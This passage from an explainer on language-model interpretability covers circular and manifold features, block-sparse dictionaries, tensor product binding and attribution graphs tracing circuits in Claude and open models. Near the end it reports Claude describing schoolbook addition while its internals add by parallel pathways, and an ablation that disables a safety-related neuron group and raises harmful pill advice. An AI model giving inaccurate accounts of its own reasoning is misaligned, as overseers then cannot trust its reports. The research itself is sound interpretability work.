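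Two models can also agree for reasons that have little to do with how they work. If they were trained on similar text, latents that track common words will match. The untrained network is a useful control because it reads the same text but has learned nothing from it. The evidence for enzymes was stronger because it came from unrelated methods, so an error in one would not have affected the others. A latent would come closest to having that kind of support if it recurred across seeds and types of SAE, did not appear in the untrained network, and affected the output in a way that someone had predicted.

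Disagreement is not conclusive either. Hu, Jiang and colleagues suggest in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) that when the parts change between runs, researchers should check whether something at another level has stayed the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found stable subspaces even though the latents were unstable, and Pythia models of very different sizes solved the John and Mary task with the same procedure. Induction heads also appeared in models of many sizes.

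Moving to a coarser description whenever a finer one fails to recur is risky. Coarse descriptions recur more easily partly because they are less specific. For example, "predicts the next token" is true of every language model but explains almost nothing about any of them. A procedure or subspace that recurs is a better candidate for a unit than a latent that doesn't, but only if we can still use it to predict what the model will do in particular cases.

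## Is the natural unit larger than a single direction?

Gerasimov and colleagues found stable subspaces underlying their unstable latents, as we would expect if the network used some planes or larger subspaces as whole units. The linear representation hypothesis usually gives each concept a single direction, which may not be enough for a concept with its own structure, such as the days of the week.

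### Adding days by turning a circle

Suppose a network represents the seven days as points on a circle in a plane, in calendar order. Neighbouring days are then 360/7 degrees apart, or about 51.4°. Adding k days turns a point (x, y) around the centre by an angle φ = k × 360/7 degrees:

new x = x cos φ − y sin φ

new y = x sin φ + y cos φ

With Monday at 0°, Friday is at 206°. Adding five days is a rotation of 257°, which gives 463°. This is the same as 103°, the position of Wednesday, so the calculation needs no special rule for crossing the end of the week. The same rotation adds five days to any starting day, so seven rotations cover all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven.

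An SAE would probably split this circle into separate latents. It can add its directions only in positive amounts, so it could cover the plane with four latents that point right, left, up and down. Friday would then need the left latent at 0.90 and the down latent at 0.43, for a penalty of 1.33λ. A single latent pointing at Friday would have a penalty of only λ, so training favours seven latents, one for each day.

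The directions' labels would be accurate, but a researcher who had only the labels couldn't tell that a turn of 257° leads from Friday to Wednesday, and would need a table of 49 separate facts. Comparing the directions themselves would let the researcher reconstruct the circle, because neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90.

### Circles inside language models

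*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic search of language models for features that span more than one direction. Any two directions form a plane, so the researchers first had to define when a plane counts as a single feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they vary independently, and breeds of dog because they are never active together. On the weekday circle, an x of 0.62 leaves only Tuesday and Sunday as possibilities, so x and y do not vary independently. Real activations meet the definition only to a degree, so the researchers scored how closely each candidate met it.

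In "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", Engels et al. sorted the latents of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder into 1,000 clusters with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. The days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Out of the 1,000 clusters, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, a measure of how poorly a feature splits into simpler ones. The team found few other interpretable examples, and they do not know whether models contain few such features or their method misses them.

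They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B, a small open model, correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the starting day to another point on the circle and set everything else in the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the starting day that later layers use. GPT-2 also has the circle but completed only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly.

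A model can also represent the months in a circle but do the arithmetic elsewhere. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they transplanted the relevant part of the activations into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer with the sum and never with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 stayed distinct, although both correspond to September.

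This addition does use circles, but they suit decimal numbers rather than months. On a circle with ten positions, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is the same point on the circle as 144°, the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Other circles have two or five positions. Feucht and colleagues traced the work to 28 MLP neurons in one layer, which fall into separate groups for the different circles. The same neurons add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A description of this mechanism needs both the neurons and the circles, because the circles explain what each group computes.

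Engels and colleagues had also found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" move the activation slightly towards Monday, as if the weekday circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) questioned this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They measured shifts of at most 6.3° for clock times, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

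They also moved the activation halfway to the next day, which changed the model's predicted time for a train by about a minute. A change of the same size outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt said "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around its edge, so the arcs did not represent doubt about which day it was.

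So only seven regions of the circle seem to be meaningful in the model. Gupta and colleagues accept that weekdays are especially likely to look this way because there are only seven of them, and that colours might behave differently. But describing weekdays with seven latents and their arrangement would lose very little, so the case for a larger unit has to rest on a quantity with many more values.

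### Counting characters along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a unit larger than a single direction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied text with lines of a fixed width, where the model has to predict each line break. This is difficult because the model receives tokens, not characters. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 52, a word that takes up nine characters, including the space before it, must go on the next line.

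The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. (Curves, surfaces and similar shapes with more dimensions are called manifolds.) A straight line would have to be very long to keep 41 clearly apart from 42 and still have room for 100, but a curve can do this in a smaller space. Gurnee and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps.

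1. Attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, which gives a position on the curve.
2. Other heads "twist" the curve to compare this position with the width of the line. The result is an estimate of the number of characters left.
3. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions. If r characters remain and the word needs w, the word fits when r − w is at least zero. In a plane with r and w as its axes, a single straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

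An SAE divides the curve among a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these latents to place cells, neurons that are each active when an animal is in a particular place. Describing the curve with latents is not wrong, but the second step is much easier to describe as an operation on the whole curve than as a long list of connections between latents.

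The researchers confirmed the account by changing the internal representation of the count, which changed the predicted line breaks. They also created an equivalent of visual illusions by inserting character sequences that disrupt the counting. One was "@@", which appears in listings of changes to computer code and draws the counting heads' attention away from the real start of the line. These illusions are good evidence for the account because it explains how they make the counting fail.

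T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* followed up the study in models with published weights. It found latents whose activity rises and falls over a range of positions in the line, and reported that automatic labels often miss their role in counting. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a similar example from one language model, in which words that rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, from perfect rhymes such as "door" through "car" to poor ones such as "wire". Twenty-three SAE latents reconstruct the curve, and they include latents with labels for words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and human evolutionary history, none of which mentions rhyme.

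The shape also affects how to intervene. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a car in a valley, and found that its activations represented the car's position along a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly over the hills. When the researchers instead moved the activation in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. This network is far simpler than a language model, but the result shows how changing one latent at a time could produce nonsense even if the latent's label is right.

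### Dictionaries made of blocks

Goodfire's researchers went on to build a dictionary whose entries have several dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call it a block-sparse featurizer. It describes an activation as

x ≈ z1D1 + z2D2 + z3D3 + …

Each D is a block of directions, and each z is a vector of a few numbers that gives a position within that block. The featurizer keeps the few blocks with the longest z and sets z to zero for the rest. The length of z measures how strongly a concept is present, and the direction of z indicates which version of the concept it is. For example, all seven weekdays could share one two-dimensional block.

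Fel and colleagues first tried this on artificial data made by adding together lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The best-matching block recovered 93–97% of the variation in a shape, compared with about 53% for the best-matching latent of an SAE. That comparison puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because no single direction can reproduce a circle. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) made the comparison fairer by also grouping an SAE's latents after training. The second column of results is for data in which some features tended to occur together.

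| Method | Independent features | Features that occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 36% | 36% |
| SAE latents in groups (best method) | 65% | 59% |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 77% | 77% |

Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. One block covered every angle and placed the curves in order around a loop. Cammarata is a co-author, and the result is compatible with his argument for neurons. *Zoom In* had already treated these neurons as a family, which Fel and colleagues found automatically as a single block. Part of the loop's structure repeats every half turn, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°.

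### What a bigger unit costs

Richer units fit more data because they are less constrained. In the smallest GPT-2, a single block of 768 dimensions would reproduce every activation perfectly without explaining any of them. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved whenever they allowed larger blocks, so reconstruction accuracy can't be used to choose the block size.

They therefore counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers the choice of active blocks, the position within each, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. A larger block reduces the error and shortens the list of active parts, but specifying a position within it takes more numbers. A dictionary of 1,000 blocks with three directions each has as many directions as one of 3,000 separate latents, but choosing 10 of the blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30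 of the latents takes about 239.

For DINOv3, an image model from Meta, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the lowest total, which was also lower than an SAE's. Blocks allowed 16 dimensions used only about three on average. These results answer the objection, because the extra dimensions could have made the descriptions longer and the blocks could have used all of them. But a short description of the activations doesn't show that later layers read them in the same blocks.

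Bigger blocks also bring back some old problems. Jerpelea and Ananthram found polysemantic three-dimensional blocks, which each contained up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. Other features split across two blocks, even when the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as there were features. With a new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks, the featurizer recovered 90% of curved features well, up from 77%. For most features in real image models, they had to remove several blocks at once to see the expected effect. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) concludes that giving a block room for a whole concept does not ensure that training puts the concept there, and proposes using labelled objects as a guide.

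All of these tests of block-sparse featurizers used artificial data or image models. Fel and colleagues suggest that the typical three dimensions may come from the visual and spatial tasks that DINOv3's representations are useful for. A dictionary of legal terms or surnames might need fewer dimensions.

### Who chased whom

Language raises another problem for single directions, because meaning depends on how concepts fit together. If the representation of a sentence is the sum of a direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Separate directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would distinguish the two sentences, but 300 nouns in 12 positions would then need 3,600 directions.

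In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution that needs fewer vectors, the tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, and each role has its own vector. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector binds the two and produces a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence. With 300 nouns and 12 positions, this needs only 312 vectors.

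For example, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1). The table leaves out the verb and separates the two rows of each grid with a slash.

| Sentence | Subject part | Object part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 4, −2 / 3, 1 |
| Dogs chase cats | 3, 3 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

Adding the plain word vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences, but their grids differ. We can recover the subject by taking the dot product of each row of a sentence's grid with the subject vector (1, 1), then dividing by 2, the subject vector's squared length. For the first sentence, this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is the vector for cats. The same calculation on the second sentence gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs.

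In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and a colleague test whether ordinary networks learn this format on their own. They fit a tensor product formula to a network's activations, replace the activations with the formula's output, and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the formula preserved an average of at least 97% of the correct answers for every type of network and task. They then studied the vectors that seven language models compute at the full stop after a list or sentence, using a separate decoder to recover the words. With the formula, the decoder perfectly recovered simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". For more complex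 sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, so the vector at the full stop seems to record each word's position more than who did what to whom.

The decoder's success does not show that the language model uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced the representations of the varying parts of the input in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks. The model's behaviour remained largely unchanged. They also edited a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject's position to the object's. The network then treated the sentence as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

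This formula is quite rigid, so it could not fit just any set of representations. If roles count from the left, for instance, the representation of the list QMZ, minus that of QS, plus that of VS, must equal that of VMZ. Having more roles did not guarantee a better fit. In the letter tasks, a scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, fit worse than the one with 21 roles based on position. The formula also worked for combinations of word and role missing from the data used to fit it, which a table of memorised pairs could not do.

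This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the possible roles in advance and used sentences built from templates, where the roles are clear. A formula that preserves the answers may also contain distinctions that the network does not make. The results describe the format of the representations, but not how the network computes them. If the results hold for ordinary text, they would help with the test of composition, because the fillers and roles would be reusable parts with a known rule for combining them.

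### A workspace of words

At a larger scale, part of the activation space may have a function of its own. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a part and calls it the J-space. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small share of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once, while the brain does the rest of its work automatically.

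The researchers find the J-space with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each input affects each output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how an activation affects the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. Averaging reduces effects peculiar to one prompt. The result links patterns of activation to words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them next. The J-space is the collection of these patterns. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers.

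Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. J-space patterns also carry intermediate reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still responded fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

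The J-space is a different kind of unit from a circle or a block. Its contents correspond to words, and each could be a single direction. It is more like a compartment of a cell, where many different molecules come into contact with the same machinery. The ablation supports this picture because the damage was selective. Damaging a network often hurts difficult tasks first, so a selective loss would be weak evidence if the researchers had removed most of the activations. But Anthropic says the J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, which makes it less likely that the amount removed explains the loss. The lens can still miss concepts that no word expresses, and these could affect the model's reasoning without appearing in the J-space.

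## Do features join into pathways that explain what a model does?

Buchner's zymase turned out to be about a dozen enzymes, and biochemists could explain fermentation only once they knew which enzymes used the products of which others. Similarly, a list of latents doesn't show how they affect one another. Latents for Texas and for capitals may both be active when a model answers "Austin", but we can't tell from this whether either one contributed to the answer. The test of composition requires researchers to show how latents affect one another and derive the model's behaviour from those connections.

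The best-known early circuit in a language model consists of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Kevin Wang and colleagues found it for the John and Mary task, which the smallest GPT-2 gets right roughly 80% of the time according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Some heads detect that John's name appears twice. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer the name movers, which are heads that copy a name, away from John. Three quantitative criteria supported the explanation but also revealed gaps in it. The researchers found the circuit through interventions on this one kind of sentence, so they would have had to start again for another task.

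### A transcoder in place of each MLP

Circuits made of latents are harder to draw because MLPs lie between latents in different layers. When one latent changes, the effect on a neuron's output depends on the neuron's other inputs, so no fixed number describes the connection between two latents.

A transcoder removes this problem because it reproduces an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can leave the neurons out. Each latent adds fixed directions to the residual stream, and later latents read the stream through fixed weights. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined transcoders with SAEs and showed that the connections are strictly linear if we take as given where each attention head attends. Researchers can then calculate the effect of one latent on another without approximation.

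Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP from that layer onwards. At layer 3, for example,

a3 = JumpReLU(E3 x3)

MLP output ≈ D1→3 a1 + D2→3 a2 + D3→3 a3

Here x3 is the residual stream, E3 is the encoder, and a1, a2 and a3 are the strengths of the latents in the first three layers. Each D holds the directions that one layer's latents add at layer 3.

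A cross-layer transcoder shortens the pathways. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. On a similar prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. However, the original model may strengthen its representation of Copenhagen step by step. If so, the shorter path is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

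### Frozen attention and error nodes

Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model. The best one for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. But a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer.

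They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt.

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends, along with the factors by which the model rescales its activations. They hold all of these fixed.
2. At each layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version. They add this difference back as an error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs or label of its own.

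The local replacement model always produces exactly the same output as the original because its error nodes add back whatever the latents fail to reconstruct. The outputs would match with any dictionary, even an empty one, so the match is not evidence that the latents are right.

### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph shows how the prompt's tokens, the latents and the error nodes contribute to the output. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the value

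edge = a × w

where a is the strength of the source on this prompt. The weight w adds up all the direct routes from the source's directions to the target's encoder, including routes through the frozen attention heads. It is constant for the prompt, although it can change on another prompt where the heads attend elsewhere.

The following numbers are invented to show how the edges into a "Texas" latent would add up.

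| Source | Strength | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" latent | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "State" latent | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Foreign cities" latent | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

If the threshold of the "Texas" latent is 1.5, it is active at strength 4. Without the "Dallas" latent, the total would be 1, which is below the threshold, so the "Texas" latent would be inactive. The test of composition requires predictions like this one, which an experimenter can check in the original model.

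Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune them. They make all the edges positive and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to a latent that promotes "Austin", the path carries 30%. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the total over paths of every length is

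A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Their default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

Finally, a researcher groups nodes with similar roles into supernodes. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. They belong in one supernode because only the initial D matters here, but their differences might matter on a prompt about digital cameras. Unlike an enzyme, which keeps its identity across reactions, a supernode is defined for a single prompt.

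### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contains a pathway with an intermediate step.

1. The token "Dallas" activates latents for the city, which activate latents for Texas.
2. The token "capital" activates latents for capitals, which activate others that promote the name of some capital.
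3. The Texas latents and the latents that promote a capital jointly activate latents that promote "Austin".

There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model may combine reasoning with a memorised association.

After choosing the labels and supernodes, the researchers intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but had little effect on the latents that promote naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" latents weakened the latents that promote naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas latents. When the researchers inhibited the latents that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

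Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the intermediate step. They took the latents for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they switched these on and inhibited the Texas latents, the model answered the original prompt about Dallas with "Sacramento". The experiment is a little like Beadle and Tatum's, in which a mutant mould grew again when fed the substance it could no longer make. In both cases, the later steps worked with an intermediate from elsewhere. Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to make larger changes when they substituted places that were not US states, perhaps because these places fitted the pathway less well.

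The evidence for the two-step pathway is good, but the interventions mostly tested the direction of each effect. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes an intervention more likely to succeed than if they had fixed it in advance.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same intermediate step and shortcut in Gemma 2 2B. Transluce found a similar pathway in Llama 3.1 8B using neurons, so the finding doesn't depend on transcoders.

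### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can test every arithmetic problem in a small range, which they cannot do for questions about cities. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found two main kinds of pathway running in parallel.

In the approximate pathway, latents for adding a number near 57 feed latents for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feed latents for a sum near 92. The last-digit pathway detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, then activates a "lookup" latent for that pair of digits. This latent activates others for sums that end in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

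The lookup step has a mathematical explanation. Suppose a latent receives an amount u from the first number and v from the second. Then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a latent's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number, its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So if the latent is above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above it for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A latent therefore cannot detect "sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model needs latents for particular combinations in between.

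When the researchers inhibited the latents for the final 6, the rest of the last-digit pathway weakened, while the approximate pathway stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the latents for the final 9 should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which pathway would fail, but not always the resulting answer.

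When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the graph for that longer conversation still contained the same parallel pathways as before. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from human explanations, while training separately shaped how it adds.

The arithmetic example also shows that labels can be unreliable. Looking only at ordinary text, the researchers mistook the lookup latent for one that detects sums ending in 5. They discovered the error because they could plot every combination of numbers, but no such plot exists for latents related to, say, refusing a request.

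The lookup latents don't show the circles that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama's addition neurons. This may be because the two studies used different models, but *The Circuits Research Landscape* suggests another reason. Transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure because their training rewards accurate reconstruction but not preserving the geometry. The pathway may therefore be correct for each sum without showing the rule that connects the sums.

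### Reusing the same parts

Like an enzyme, the lookup latent for 6 and 9 can take part in more than one pathway. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements where an observation began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995, which the model can get by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the latent with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is stronger evidence of a general function than another sum would be, because the citation contains no explicit addition problem.

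When Claude completed "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues found that separate groups of latents represented the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to and the language. When they replaced the operation with latents from an English prompt about synonyms, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language, without changing the other two parts.

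These swaps are some of the best evidence that latents compose. However, the synonym latents took over only at about four times their normal strength, so the experiment may have pushed the model outside its usual way of working. Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The pathway has the same outline in each language, but its most influential latents vary.

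A pathway can also connect distant points in a text. Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, and they influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers then switched on latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Claude does not always plan ahead or the transcoder missed some plans.

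### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error nodes account for part of the shortfall. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through latents. The two rows below are for one representative prompt in the 18-layer model.

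| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Influence from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two methods explain almost the same share of each node's input, but losses compound along a path. If each step explains 80%, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps, and if each step explains 78%, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps. These path lengths come from the other prompt mentioned above, so the match is rough, but the compounding explains why shorter paths help so much.

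Error nodes can dominate when the text is unusual. Claude refused a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization that asked for malware. Nearly all the important nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Safety investigators would particularly want an explanation for this kind of prompt.

Researchers also have to check whether the edges they can see match the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off latents and measured the effect on later ones. The ranking of the effects matched the graph's predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. They also compared the whole pattern of changes in the original model with that in the local replacement model. The two agreed well one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. The graphs are therefore more reliable for identifying which latents matter than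 for predicting the exact result of changing them.

### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention makes the edges easy to calculate, but the resulting graph doesn't explain why each head attends where it does. For example, Claude continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the important part, which is how an induction head picks out "Sally" by matching the word "Aunt" before it.

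Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing part. A head's score for an earlier position depends on the activations at both positions. If we write each as a sum of latents' directions, the score is

(f1d1 + f2d2 + …) · W(g1e1 + g2e2 + …)

Here f and d are the strengths and directions of the latents at the current position, g and e are those at the earlier one, and W contains the head's weights. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of latents, such as f1g2(d1 · We2). With 100 active latents at each position, each head has 10,000 of these terms, which the researchers sort by size. Constants and reconstruction errors add further terms.

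In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the latents for an aunt's or uncle's name from these heads' scores, about 3–10% of the total, the model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead.

They also asked Claude whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they conflicted. Replacing the "yellow" latents with "red" ones in the scores shifted attention from the first set of heads to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with "yellow". The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Checking an answer and producing one may therefore use different pathways.

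The method explains only part of how attention works. The share of attention a head gives to each position depends on all the positions competing for it, and the researchers still have to look for the important competitors by hand. To identify which heads carry each edge, they replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer, which lost the exact linear connections through the MLPs. When Claude chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, "correct answer" latents guided its attention, but error nodes hid part of how those latents became active.

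*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its attention heads use fewer connections between positions. Explaining 90% of an edge then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. The retrained model's pathways are easier to read, but they may differ from those of the original model.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead replaces attention with interpretable parts, much as transcoders replace MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. The examples include a new version of the Dallas-to-Austin graph that includes nodes for attention.

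### Latents that stay silent

Attribution graphs show only active latents, but a model's answer can depend on a latent being inactive. For example, Claude has latents that promote saying it can't answer, and these are suppressed by latents for familiar people and questions. If someone asks about Michael Jordan, the suppressed latents are missing from the graph, even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers.

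Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed latents by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". This works when a researcher suspects what might have been suppressed and can write a suitable second prompt. Otherwise, the researcher has to find the relevant inactive latents among tens of millions of others. A biochemist who measured only working enzymes would have the same trouble finding out what a drug had blocked.

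### Open tools and automatic labels

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for drawing these graphs on models with published weights. Within months, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found latents that help interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may or may not be the object of "changed". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the library to Gemma 3 models that accept images. Drawing a graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on one high-end processor.

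Understanding the graph takes longer, and a researcher may need one or two hours to label and group its nodes. The work also depends on judgement, so another researcher might choose different supernodes. Several teams have tried to automate this step. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents by their activity on related prompts written by a language model.

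Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group MLP neurons by what they do in the circuit. For each neuron, they calculate how much each input token contributes to its activity and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. They compare two neurons on both measures and combine the similarities p and q, with negative values set to zero, as

2pq/(p + q)

If two neurons have similar inputs (0.9) but different effects (0.1), their combined score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps neurons with opposite effects out of the same group. A language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another model tests the descriptions by using them to predict the measurements.

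They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions about state capitals. Switching off whole groups on the Dallas prompt gave these results:

| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| First token of a capital's name | Texas 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| Neurons that suppress southern capitals | Austin 98.4% |

The effects are consistent with the labels, which no human wrote. Switching off most other groups one at a time had little effect. Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that leads the model to recommend taking several leftover pills at once. When they switched off a group that responded to "pills" and usually steered the answer towards safety, harmful advice rose from 28% of responses to 88%. The share of incoherent responses also rose, from 5% to about 20%, so the intervention did more than remove a safeguard.

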